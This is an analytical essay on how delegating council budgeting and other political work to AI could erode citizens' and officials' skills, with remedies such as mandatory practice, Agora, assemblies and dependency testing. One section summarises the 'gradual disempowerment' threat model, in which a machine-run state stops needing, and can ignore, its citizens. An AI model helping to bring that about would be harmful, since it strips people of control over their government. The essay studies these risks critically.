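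Real councillors would not all start or stop delegating at the same time, because they differ in ability and can misjudge both themselves and the machine. Those who overrate themselves would delegate later and take work back sooner, so some overconfidence might help a council keep its skill.

### New councillors who never learned

Council membership also changes over decades. If 5 percent of councillors leave each year and their replacements start with no skill, the effect on average skill is the same as raising the forgetting rate from 0.1 to 0.15. Average skill then settles at 0.67 in a council that makes every decision and at 0.17 in one that makes a tenth of them.

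Turnover also changes the kind of loss, from atrophy to failure to acquire the skill. In the early years of delegation, most councillors have forgotten something they once knew. After thirty years, only about a fifth of them served before delegation began, and most of the rest never had the skill. If a researcher then asked councillors whether they had become worse at budgeting, most could truthfully answer no.

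This would make little difference if newcomers could learn as easily as veterans relearn. But people may learn politics mainly from skilled colleagues, in which case learning slows as those colleagues become scarce. One can represent this by multiplying the learning term by S, which gives λpS(1 − S). With the same illustrative numbers, and again without turnover, the council now settles at quite different levels.

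| Share of decisions the council makes | Skill if people can learn alone | Skill if they need skilled colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Half | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| A tenth | 0.23 | 0 |

If people need skilled colleagues to learn from, a council that makes less than a third of its decisions itself eventually loses the skill completely. A council that starts with a skill level of 0.01 and makes every decision would need about 21 years to recover to 0.33, compared with less than a year and a half if its members could learn alone.

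Politics probably falls between the two columns. New councillors can learn a good deal from old budgets, as the Finnish accountants did from old forms, but they can't learn from a document why a particular group of residents will never agree to a swimming pool.

### Insurance that nobody buys

The councillors' rule does not account for the chance that the machine will fail. Suppose the machine's quality is 0.8, so that each decision it makes is 0.05 better than a skilled council's. If it breaks down for a year after the council's skill has fallen to 0.23, each decision the council makes that year is 0.52 worse than a skilled council's. With these numbers, delegation benefits the town only if breakdowns happen less often than about one year in eleven.

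A resident may be better off letting her own skill decline even when the town would gain from her keeping it. Suppose staying good enough at budgets to help when the machine breaks down takes £200 worth of her time a year, her help would save the town £20,000, and breakdowns happen one year in twenty. Her skill is then worth an average of £1,000 a year to the town, but if 20,000 residents share the benefit equally, her own share is 5 pence. She would be £199.95 a year better off relying on the machine and hoping that her neighbours stay in practice, and the same is true for each of them.

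Economists call such a benefit a public good. It reaches even people who did nothing to provide it, so people provide too little of it. These figures are invented, but in any large town the resident's share would be small. She might still study the budget because she enjoys it or thinks she should. Councillors have a career reason to understand the budget. But most of the skill remains after four years of heavy delegation, so councillors, like Šucha's managers, may have left their posts before the harm appears.

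Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar's *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (2026) turns a similar argument into a formal model. The model assumes that a good decision needs two kinds of knowledge. *AI and Collective Knowledge* (2026), a summary by MIT's Stone Center, which published the model, gives the example of an investor who needs general knowledge of how stocks and bonds work and specific knowledge of her own income, plans and tolerance for risk. People who make the effort to learn acquire both kinds at once, and a little of what they find out adds to the general knowledge that everyone shares.

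An AI agent that recommends an investment supplies the knowledge specific to that decision, so people make less effort to learn. Each person decides at least as well as before, but together they add less to the general knowledge everyone shares. With less general knowledge in the next period, effort is less rewarding, and people try even less. If effort falls sharply enough when good advice is available, there can be two steady states, one with plenty of general knowledge and one with none. As the AI's recommendations become more accurate, a society becomes more likely to end up with none, and above a certain accuracy it always does. People would therefore be best off with recommendations of intermediate accuracy. Better ways of pooling what people learn always help.

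The model has no measured parameters, and the paper has not been peer reviewed. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026), an appraisal of the model, notes that the result depends on how strongly people cut their effort when AI advice improves, which nobody has measured. It also objects to the assumption that AI cannot produce general knowledge. Acemoglu and colleagues relax that assumption in an extension where AI generates some data. If that data is not a perfect substitute for what people find out, knowledge still falls to a low level, but not to zero. They derive the trap mathematically, but knowledge disappears completely only if human effort is its sole source.

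That assumption may fit politics better than science. Acemoglu and colleagues themselves mention that AI has helped design new proteins. But much of what residents know about their town, such as which compromises people there have accepted before, comes from taking part in politics and seeing one another do so.

The best evidence for the mechanism comes from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions in public. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* cites a 25 percent fall in public knowledge sharing there, and Acemoglu and colleagues think the evidence strongly indicates that people had turned to AI tools for the same help. The fall does not show that programmers know less. A programmer who asks a chatbot may solve her problem just as well, but nobody else can read the answer. Similarly, if a resident asks a chatbot about the budget instead of asking at a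 public hearing, the other residents don't hear the answer.

Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, also objects that the model's generations are identical and never overlap, so there are no older people to teach the young. Robbins argues that including them would change the results about stability. Older people might well delay a collapse, but only while they had skills to pass on, and they would help much less if their whole generation had grown up with the machine.

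According to the Stone Center, a society in the trap would need a temporary moratorium on AI agents to rebuild its knowledge, and then a permanent cap on their accuracy. The council that switched its machine off for two years faced a similar choice, but needed no cap afterwards because the machine had already deteriorated.

### Thresholds and points of no return

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, claim to have found the level of AI capability at which human skill collapses. They are electrical engineers, and their model closely resembles the version of the council in which people need skilled colleagues. With one symbol changed to avoid confusion with δ above, their equations are

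dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

dD/dt = γ(K − H)D(1 − D) + σD²(1 − D)

H is human capability, D is the share of tasks that people delegate, and K is the capability of the AI. In the first equation, people learn only from tasks they do themselves, and learn faster if they already know something. They forget in proportion to how much they delegate. Because ε is set at 0.01 rather than zero, people with no skill can still learn, but very slowly. In the second equation, delegation spreads when the AI is better than people and when other people are already delegating.

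Park and colleagues took the forgetting rate β from studies of skill, including those of the Turkish students and the Polish doctors. For each of four fields, they chose the rate that reproduced a single observed decline. They acknowledge that a formula with one adjustable number can always do this. Some of these declines may not have been forgetting, since the Turkish students were learning new material. Park and colleagues also treat a 38 percent failure rate among airline pilots as a 38 percent loss of ability, which assumes that nearly all the pilots would once have passed.

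Park and colleagues' broadest test used school mathematics scores from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022, with internet use as a proxy for delegation. The first equation matched the 102 scores closely with only three adjustable numbers. But much else changed in schools over those years, and they accept that the match does not establish a cause. They also took the level of delegation from the internet-use data instead of calculating it with the second equation, so the scores did not test that equation, which produces the feedback that causes the tipping.

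The threshold comes from a simulation of 100 artificial people. When K was below 0.80, average capability stayed above 0.80. It fell most steeply at a K of about 0.85 and was 0.16 at a K of 0.90. Park and colleagues assumed values for the strength of social pressure and for the share of tasks AI can do, which they put at 70 percent. Without random fluctuations, their equations have a stable state of full skill for any K below 1. They attribute the collapse at lower values of K to chance events that push people into dependence. They call the threshold a "model-derived hypothesis" and say the evidence supports their forgetting rates but does not yet support a tipping point.

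They nevertheless compare it with real systems. They divide AI scores on four tests of knowledge, programming, medicine and law by expert human scores, which puts GPT-4 at 0.86 in March 2023 and GPT-4.1 at 0.96 two years later. If this were a good measure, people would have been past the threshold for years. But none of the tests involves bargaining with an opponent or persuading neighbours to come to a meeting, so the scores provide little evidence about K for political skills.

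Park and colleagues also examined the hope that people will use the time AI saves them to get better at something else. Their simulated people had two skills. When the AI could do only one of them, people who put all the saved time into the other gained slightly overall. When it could do both, both skills collapsed. This fits Vallor's doubt that people would keep the higher-level work for long.

Whether the loss could be undone depends on the factor (H + ε) in the learning term, which expresses Park and colleagues' axiom that learning requires existing capability. Without that factor, people who stopped delegating would recover quickly, as they do in the first version of the council. Irreversibility therefore follows from the axiom, although Park and colleagues write that it emerges from the mathematics and is not an assumption.

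The paper's estimates of recovery time are also inconsistent. In one place it gives about 2,000 time units to climb from zero to half of full capability, and in another it gives a recovery time of 77.8 with the same ε. Solving its equation with its baseline values, including a learning rate α of 0.05, gives about 92. The largest figure equals 1/(αε), which describes the very slow start and ignores how learning speeds up as people gain skill. The warning that a society might need centuries to recover from a decade of delegation is therefore stated much too confidently, especially as the time unit has no fixed length.

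Sahoo's model allows no recovery at all. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, argues that governments will attend to visible crises and neglect slow risks, because AI systems that select information for attention will make the crises seem more urgent. Officials who could have planned ahead spend their time on emergencies or leave. The institution then finds human deliberation slow and expensive, and delegates more. Sahoo describes the institution's capacity to challenge the AI by

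Cₜ₊₁ = Cₜ(1 − δDₜ − α[unused])

where C is capacity, D is the share of decisions delegated, and the last term applies only in years when the capacity goes unused. Sahoo sets δ at 0.08 and α at 0.09, so full delegation without any practice removes 17 percent of the remaining capacity every year.

This equation has no learning term, so C can never go up. Even if an institution delegated only one decision in ten and practised constantly on the other nine, its capacity would halve about every 86 years. In the first version of the council, by contrast, making nine-tenths of the decisions keeps skill at 0.73, almost as high as before. Sahoo tried faster and slower rates of decline and found that the point of no return always came, after anything from 8 to 50 years. He takes this as a sign that the conclusion is robust, but no choice of positive rates could have produced a recovery in this equation.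 He leaves recovery out because he argues that institutions will not pay to rebuild human expertise when AI is cheaper. This may be true, but the simulation does not test it.

The rates come from work on other subjects, including manufacturing, prison privatisation and memory. For the rate at which unused skills fade, Sahoo cites *No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory*, even though Lewandowsky and colleagues argue in that paper that such memory does not decay with time. His historical test is weak too. He reports that US federal spending on prevention fell from 150 billion dollars in 2007 to 92 billion in 2024, and its share of all federal spending from about 86 to 52 percent. The federal government spent about 2.7 trillion dollars in 2007, so 150 billion cannot have been 86 percent of it. Even correct figures would only measure budgets, and an agency can lose money without its staff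 becoming less able.

### Countries with and without practice

The model with the most historical data behind it concerns whole countries. In *Democratic Capital*, Persson and Tabellini (2006) studied about 150 countries over 150 years. They assume that a country builds up democratic capital while it is a democracy and gradually loses it otherwise. Democratic capital behaves much like the council's skill, with p equal to 1 under democracy and 0 under autocracy, except that a country also gains capital from having democratic neighbours.

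Persson and Tabellini estimated that democracies with more democratic capital are more likely to remain democracies, and that autocracies with more of it are more likely to become democratic. They also found that democratic capital helps economic growth indirectly, by making a successful coup less likely. Theirs is the only one of these models estimated from real changes of regime. But they inferred democratic capital from a country's history and location rather than observing it directly. They mention culture and independent media as examples of what it might consist of. Political skill could be part of it, but the data cannot show how large a part.

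The direction of causation is also uncertain. A country where democracy works well for some other reason will probably keep it for a long time and so build up a long record. *Democratic capital* (Persson and Tabellini, 2009) allows for such differences between countries and words the result more cautiously, saying that the capital "appears to reduce" the chance of leaving democracy.

In their model, no loss of democratic capital is too great to recover from. A country that becomes democratic again starts to rebuild its capital and can draw on its neighbours' experience as it does. This is some reason to doubt that people can learn politics only from skilled people in their own town or country. The comparison with automation is loose, though, because an autocracy takes away power, practice and often a free press together, whereas a machine that writes the budget takes away only some of the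 practice.

### Power without skill, and skill without power

Lost skill may be irrelevant, because people could lose control of a machine-run government that no longer depended on them, however able they were. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) supports this objection more than it supports the fear of atrophy.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments serve their citizens partly because they need people to pay taxes, staff the police and the army, and obey most laws without being forced. If AI came to produce most of a country's wealth, the government could tax that instead. If machines did the policing, no officer could refuse to fire on a crowd. Elections might continue, but a government would have less to lose by ignoring the result. This argument would hold even if citizens kept all their political skills.

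Kulveit and colleagues' closest real example is the rentier state, which relies on income such as oil revenue and so has less need of its citizens' taxes. But it is hard to tell from such states whether lost power or lost skill matters more, because the two occur together. As Kulveit and colleagues note, people who pay no tax also take less part in politics, so they lose practice along with bargaining power. Norway was already an established democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it has remained one. That might be because its citizens and institutions had long experience of self-government, or because the government kept taxing people heavily and so still needed them.

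*Gradual Disempowerment* argues that the loss of human influence would be "effectively irreversible" because each loss makes the next more likely. For example, companies that no longer need workers can use their wealth to lobby against laws that protect workers. This is plausible, but the paper gives no equations or data for it, so we can't tell how strong the effect would have to be before nobody could reverse it.

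Skill enters Kulveit and colleagues' argument in one place, where they expect people and firms to stop investing in abilities that they think machines will soon replace. In the council model, members would put less effort into learning before the machine was any good, which would make them easier to replace. If this halved λ to 0.15, a council that made all its own decisions would settle at 0.60, and a machine of quality 0.61 would be enough to tip it.

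The objection is right that skill without power may achieve little, as the lawyers who advised against Robodebt found. But people also need skill to use the power they have. Factory workers whose labour is essential still have to organise a strike, and citizens would have to bargain for lasting rights while the government still needed them. The imaginary council kept all its legal authority but could not write a decent budget. The power explanation predicts that governments will ignore capable citizens once they no longer depend on them, while the skill explanation predicts that people who still have the final say will use it increasingly badly.

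Jedlička (2026) thinks in *Why do we need social singularity?* that scenarios like Kulveit's are unlikely to unfold as described, because they contain only feedback that makes matters worse. In his view, people notice what is happening to them, form movements and fight back, so a trend can stall or reverse. This is a fair criticism of the models, since neither the council's rule nor Park and Sahoo's equations include public anger. It is less fair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do consider whether the state could restrain the economy or voters could restrain the state. They answer that each remedy tends to move the problem elsewhere. For instance, if the state shared out the wealth that AI produced, citizens would depend on the state for their income. Jedlička's evidence consists of historical analogies, which he offers mainly as illustrations.

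In the council model, a public backlash against the machine has a lasting effect only if practice can make the councillors better than the machine. Suppose a scandal leads residents to force the council to work without it for two years. The council's skill would rise from 0.23 to about 0.52. If the machine's quality were 0.5, the councillors would be slightly better than it and would keep the work. If its quality were 0.9, they would hand the work back as soon as the ban ended, however long they had practised, because even a fully practised council reaches only 0.75.

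## Ways of keeping political skills in use

In the council model, residents switched off the machine only after a scandal, and by then most of the skill was gone. A town could act sooner by requiring the council to work without the machine at set times, buying software that teaches people as it helps them, or giving residents more decisions to make themselves. Airlines have the most experience with required practice because regulators have promoted it for more than a decade.

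### Flying by hand

In January 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sent airlines a notice, *Manual Flight Operations*. Flight data had shown an increase in errors when pilots flew by hand, and the FAA thought that constant autopilot use could weaken their ability to recover from trouble. The notice encouraged airlines to let pilots fly manually when the workload was low, but it was only advice. Later that year the FAA published a binding rule that required airlines, by 2019, to make pilots practise certain manoeuvres by hand in a simulator. These included flight without reliable airspeed readings, the problem that began the Air France 447 accident.

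*Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016), an audit by the U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General, found that three years after the notice, the FAA did not know whether pilots were flying by hand any more often. Only two of the nine airlines the auditors visited had analysed how much their pilots used the autopilot, and two discouraged manual flying in normal conditions. One airline allowed it in "low-threat" environments, but its managers said their pilots rarely or never flew in such environments. A pilot who examined others for the FAA told the auditors that most turned on the autopilot as soon as they could during a test, to avoid mistakes.

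The FAA's later guidance, *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (2017), is more detailed but still not binding. It suggests that pilots sometimes fly the whole departure and arrival by hand, and perhaps the whole flight, when the captain judges it safe. It advises against quotas, such as ten hours a month, unless scientific evidence supports them. The FAA then funded MITRE's *SAFO Survey for Training*, which asked airlines what they had done in response. Their answers could show whether airlines changed their policies, but not whether pilots flew better.

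European regulators are more cautious about manual flying practice with passengers on board. According to FlightGlobal, they object that flight data show more unstable approaches when airlines allow it. EASA's *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025), a bulletin from the European Union's aviation safety agency, reports that airline policies still range from using full automation except at take-off and landing to switching it off whenever possible. The safety data that airlines collect can also discourage practice. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* lists pilots' fear of being flagged by monitoring software as one cause of declining skill.

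None of this shows whether the regulators' measures preserved any skill. The best evidence that practice preserves skill comes from *Flying the Needles*, in which 126 airline pilots flew an approach by hand. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month, strayed further from the correct path than short-haul pilots. The pilots were not randomly assigned to long or short routes, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Some practice seems to do little good. Rehearsing instrument failures had not helped the Boeing 747 pilots, and Werfelman (2015) reports in *Use It or Lose It* that this may be because their airlines had covered only a few familiar failures.

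### One budget in four

A council could adopt a similar rule and write every fourth budget without the system. If terms last four years, every councillor who serves a full term would then write exactly one budget by hand. A five-year interval would leave one term in five without any practice. The rule would therefore be most useful against failure to acquire the skill, which is probably the larger problem in elected bodies. The second or third year of the term seems best, because new members barely know the town's finances in the first year, and the election in the last year gives each party a reason to exploit the other's mistakes.

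The council model gives a rough idea of the benefit. With the same invented rates of learning and forgetting, a council that delegates nine-tenths of its decisions settles at a skill of 0.23. If it made all its own decisions in every fourth year, its skill would be about 0.44 just before the practice year and 0.54 just after. That is roughly twice as high, but still well below the 0.75 of a council that never delegates.

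The council's decisions in the practice year would average about 0.50, compared with 0.80 from a good machine. Spread over four years, that is a loss of roughly 0.075 a year. But if the machine broke down, the council would do about 0.26 better than one that had never practised. With these numbers, the practice is worthwhile as insurance only if the machine fails about one year in every four or five. A town with a reliable supplier would need some other reason to adopt the rule, such as having councillors who can hold the supplier to account.

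A council that practises writing its own budget can limit the harm from its mistakes. The finance office could withhold the machine's draft until the council had provisionally approved its own, then compare the two before the final vote. This should catch errors such as a missing payment to the flood-defence fund, and it would show councillors where they had gone wrong. But they might take less care if they knew the machine would check their work. Alternatively, the council could write a quarter of the budget by hand every year. Its mistakes would be smaller, but if that quarter covered only parks and libraries, councillors would never have to choose between funding a park and funding a care home.

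The burdens would also fall unevenly. Finance staff would work longer hours, and taxpayers would pay for them. If councillors underestimated the cost of home care, the residents who depend on it would suffer most, while those who pay for private carers would hardly notice. Much of the benefit would go to people living in the town years later. A reserve fund to correct mistakes in essential services would make the rule fairer but would require some extra money.

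The FAA's objection to quotas applies here, since nobody has shown that one budget in four is the right number. But the experience of the airline with the "low-threat" policy suggests a risk in leaving the timing to the council, which could find a reason to call every year too difficult. Research could eventually settle the interval. Werfelman notes that the 1971 experiment on how fast pilots forget helped regulators set limits on time away from flying. Pilots may fly by sight without passengers after almost two years away, but may fly on instruments, which demands more thought, after no more than six months. An equivalent study of budgeting would have to test councillors at several intervals after their last budget.

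### Software that trains people to agree

Agora, the program in which 44 American students drafted policies, gives people practice at finding a consensus. To build it, Ravi and colleagues had an AI system interview 90 people living in the United States about their lives and their views on the minimum wage and on hiring foreign workers. When a student writes a policy, a language model uses each interview to predict how strongly that person would support it. The student can click on a person to hear about a minute of the interview, chosen to explain the predicted view. The student then revises the policy and sees how the predicted support changes.

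Ravi and colleagues randomly assigned students to either the full program or a version that showed only how support was distributed, without the voices or reasons. The sessions lasted 30 to 45 minutes. Students with the full program rated their understanding of other people's perspectives at 5.6 out of 7, compared with 4.7 in the other group. Their policies also scored higher for acknowledging other views (0.59 versus 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1). The policies were not reliably more specific or better justified, and the students did not report reliably larger gains in problem-solving or in weighing arguments by themselves.

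Unsurprisingly, students who could hear other people's views mentioned them more often. Both groups ended with about the same predicted support, between 70 and 75 percent. Some students who couldn't hear those views reached that level by being vague, and one admitted trying to "convolute the statement". Politicians do this too, but the program isn't meant to teach it. Ravi and colleagues acknowledge that rewarding students for predicted support may have discouraged clear, well-argued policies.

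Students might also learn what works on the language model, which may not persuade people. The model's predictions matched the interviewees' stated positions 82 percent of the time, but Ravi and colleagues checked this only for the two original proposals, not for the students' revisions. One student added a subsidy for small businesses and was frustrated that the model seemed to ignore it. A real opponent could have said why the subsidy was not enough, or asked for something else in exchange.

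The trial compared two versions of an AI program, so it cannot show whether either teaches more than an ordinary discussion. Ravi and colleagues also do not know whether the gains last beyond one session. They suggest studying whether Agora improves later face-to-face discussions, which would be a much better test.

DemocracyNext's *How can DelibTech strengthen citizens' capacities to deliberate?* proposes a similar test for all such software. DemocracyNext, an organisation that works on citizens' assemblies, borrows the scientist David Krakauer's distinction between tools that complement an ability and tools that compete with it. An abacus complements arithmetic, because people who train with one stay good at arithmetic after they put it away. A tool competes with an ability if people are worse at the task once the tool is gone. DemocracyNext applies this distinction to seven abilities that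 it calls deliberative muscles, including reasoning, listening to others, imagining alternatives and guiding a group discussion.

DemocracyNext would let AI transcribe, translate and schedule meetings, because participants learn little from doing these things. It would accept an AI's first summary of the evidence if time were short and participants then questioned it. It would not let AI make sense of the discussion for them or take over leading it. These recommendations are plausible, but DemocracyNext acknowledges that many tools have not been through the test it proposes, so it has to reason about their likely effects.

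In *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*, Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) also argue that AI should assist citizens and never decide for them. They want it to make information easier to reach without hurrying the thinking that follows. But they would give it a larger role than DemocracyNext would, having it moderate discussions among tens of thousands of people and summarise contributions that trained facilitators would otherwise have to read and sort. How much practice residents lose depends on who would have done this work. They lose little if AI replaces a consultant from another city, but a good deal if they used to take turns chairing the meeting themselves.

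Neither proposal includes a measurement of what citizens can do afterwards. The nearest evidence is still from the Turkish trial, where the hint-giving tutor avoided the harm that the ordinary chatbot caused but taught students no more than textbooks did.

### Assemblies and participatory budgets

Towns can also create new opportunities to practise political skills. In a citizens' assembly, a broadly representative group chosen by lottery hears evidence, discusses it and makes recommendations. In participatory budgeting, residents propose and vote on ways to spend part of a public budget. The Brazilian city of Porto Alegre, whose council later passed the ordinance that ChatGPT had drafted, began doing this in 1989.

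There is some evidence that people remain more politically active after taking part in an assembly. DemocracyNext cites studies in which assembly members became more tolerant of opposing views, felt more confident that they could influence politics, and talked about politics more with family and colleagues. Enríquez and colleagues cite others that found gains in factual knowledge. One of the better-designed studies, America in One Room, brought more than 500 randomly selected American voters together for a long weekend in 2019. Fishkin and colleagues (2024) compared participants with a control group a year later and still found differences in how the two groups voted, which they attributed to participants' greater political engagement.

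In *Testing the Participation Hypothesis*, Johnson, Carlson and Reynolds (2021) matched New York City residents who took part in participatory budgeting with similar residents who had not. They estimated that participation raised the probability of voting by 8.4 percentage points on average. This is larger than the effect of jury service, but courts summon jurors, whereas these residents volunteered. Some may already have been getting more interested in politics, and matching on past behaviour can't fully rule that out.

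These studies have the same gap as the natural experiments. They measured knowledge, confidence, attitudes and turnout, but did not test whether former members could judge a new question better than other people. Assembly members also have professional facilitators and balanced evidence. Someone who reasons well under those conditions may still struggle at a heated public meeting that has neither.

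Few people get to take part in a citizens' assembly. DemocracyNext counts more than 1,000 assemblies and similar processes worldwide, and Enríquez and colleagues put the typical size of an assembly at 50 to 200 people. If those sizes hold for all of them, between 50,000 and 200,000 people have taken part. In a town of 20,000, an annual assembly of 50 would reach 1,000 residents in twenty years, or 5%, even if nobody served twice. That might be enough to produce a few hundred residents who can follow the council closely, but it would not give most people practice at governing, and it would not help councillors and officials, who have the most skill to lose. Participatory budgeting can involve far more people, but many of them only choose from a finished list of projects, which takes a few minutes.

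### Measuring what officials can do alone

In an essay for Social Europe, Šucha proposes that public institutions regularly test what their staff can do without AI and track the gap between assisted and unassisted performance, which he calls a dependency index. He argues that the European Union's AI Act can't detect a decline in officials' abilities because it assesses AI systems one at a time, while the harm comes from dozens of unremarkable systems that officials use throughout the day. Testing the officials themselves would measure the combined effect.

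The gap between assisted and unassisted scores could be misleading by itself. Suppose a town's finance officers score 80 with the system and 70 without it. If a better system later raises the assisted score to 95 and the officers still score 70 alone, the gap grows from 10 points to 25, although nobody has lost any skill. If both scores instead fall by 20 points, the gap is still 10. An institution should track the unassisted score against a fixed standard, and use the gap only to estimate how much worse its work would be if the system failed.

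Tests of political skill should also track veterans and newcomers separately. Following each person's score over time would show whether veterans are losing the skill, and comparing recruits after two years in the job with earlier recruits at the same stage would show whether newcomers are failing to acquire it. An average of all staff would mix the two effects, and would also fall whenever an experienced officer retired.

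Asking officials to rate their own skills would be cheaper than testing them, but unreliable. The Office of Inspector General describes a 2010 study of 30 American airline pilots, 80 percent of whom said they usually flew by hand below 10,000 feet. Their average scores for flying by hand still fell short of the FAA's standard. The choice of task also matters. In *Flightpath Management* (2022), the FAA warns that pilots know many of the required exercises so well that these may not measure their underlying skill. It recommends adding unexpected ones, such as a long visual approach without the usual aids. Similarly, a finance office could be told on the morning of the test that the central government had withdrawn a grant halfway through the year.

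Some of the judgment that Šucha most wants to protect, such as knowing which groups will quietly block a proposal, would be difficult to test. Examiners could ask a whole team to predict how particular groups will react to a real plan and then check the predictions, but this would take months and yield only a few predictions a year. Small offices' average scores would also vary by chance. If luck moves each person's score by about 15 points from one test to the next, the average for an office of six would still move by about 6. Towns would have to pool their results to detect a gradual decline.

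Someone from outside should run the tests, because a manager who has saved money by automating a team has little reason to look for lost skill. Even the FAA, which shared the auditors' concern about pilots, declined to develop metrics on which to base their training in monitoring instruments. The index would suit officials better than politicians, since publishing a politician's low score before an election would give whoever set the test a great deal of influence over the vote. The index would also only detect a loss of skill, so to prevent one Šucha relies on a second measure, in which institutions decide in advance which work AI may not take over. He has no evidence yet that either measure preserves skill.

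### Practice without consequences

A test, a session with Agora and a practice budget that nobody adopts have no effect on public life. If Mill, Tocqueville and the Cosmos Institute essay are right that responsibility is important, such exercises might make people better only at the exercises themselves. One student who used Agora suggested passing its results to elected representatives because that "would feel a lot more real".

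Aviation offers some evidence that exercises can also fail because they are predictable. The Office of Inspector General cites a 2013 NASA study that presented pilots with simulated emergencies, sometimes in the predictable way that airlines use in training and sometimes less predictably. What the pilots had learned in training did not carry over well to the less predictable emergencies. Both kinds were simulated, so a lack of real consequences can't explain the difference. Making exercises less predictable might help even if they have no real consequences.

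An exercise can reproduce some of the benefits of responsibility. A prize might make people try as hard, and a council could get feedback by comparing an old practice forecast with the actual revenue. The experience of facing a neighbour whose library one has closed is harder to reproduce. The objection is therefore more serious for bargaining and deliberation than for finding errors or making forecasts. Responsibility also does not guarantee learning, as the case of the Finnish accountants showed.

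Researchers could test the objection with neighbourhood funds like those in the trial proposed earlier. They would randomly assign residents to three groups, all working without AI. The first group would spend real money on its own street. The second would make the same decisions on paper, with a cash prize for the best plans, and the third would do the same without a prize. The two groups working on paper would hear how similar projects had turned out elsewhere, so that they also got feedback. Several months later, everyone would take the same test on a new case.

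If the residents who spent real money did better than those competing for a prize, they would have learned something from responsibility that effort and feedback alone did not teach. If those two groups did equally well and the third did worse, a prize would be enough. If all three did equally well in a trial large enough to detect a difference, the objection would be wrong for the skills tested. The council could then practise on budgets it never adopts, so nobody would lose a care home place because of a councillor's mistake.
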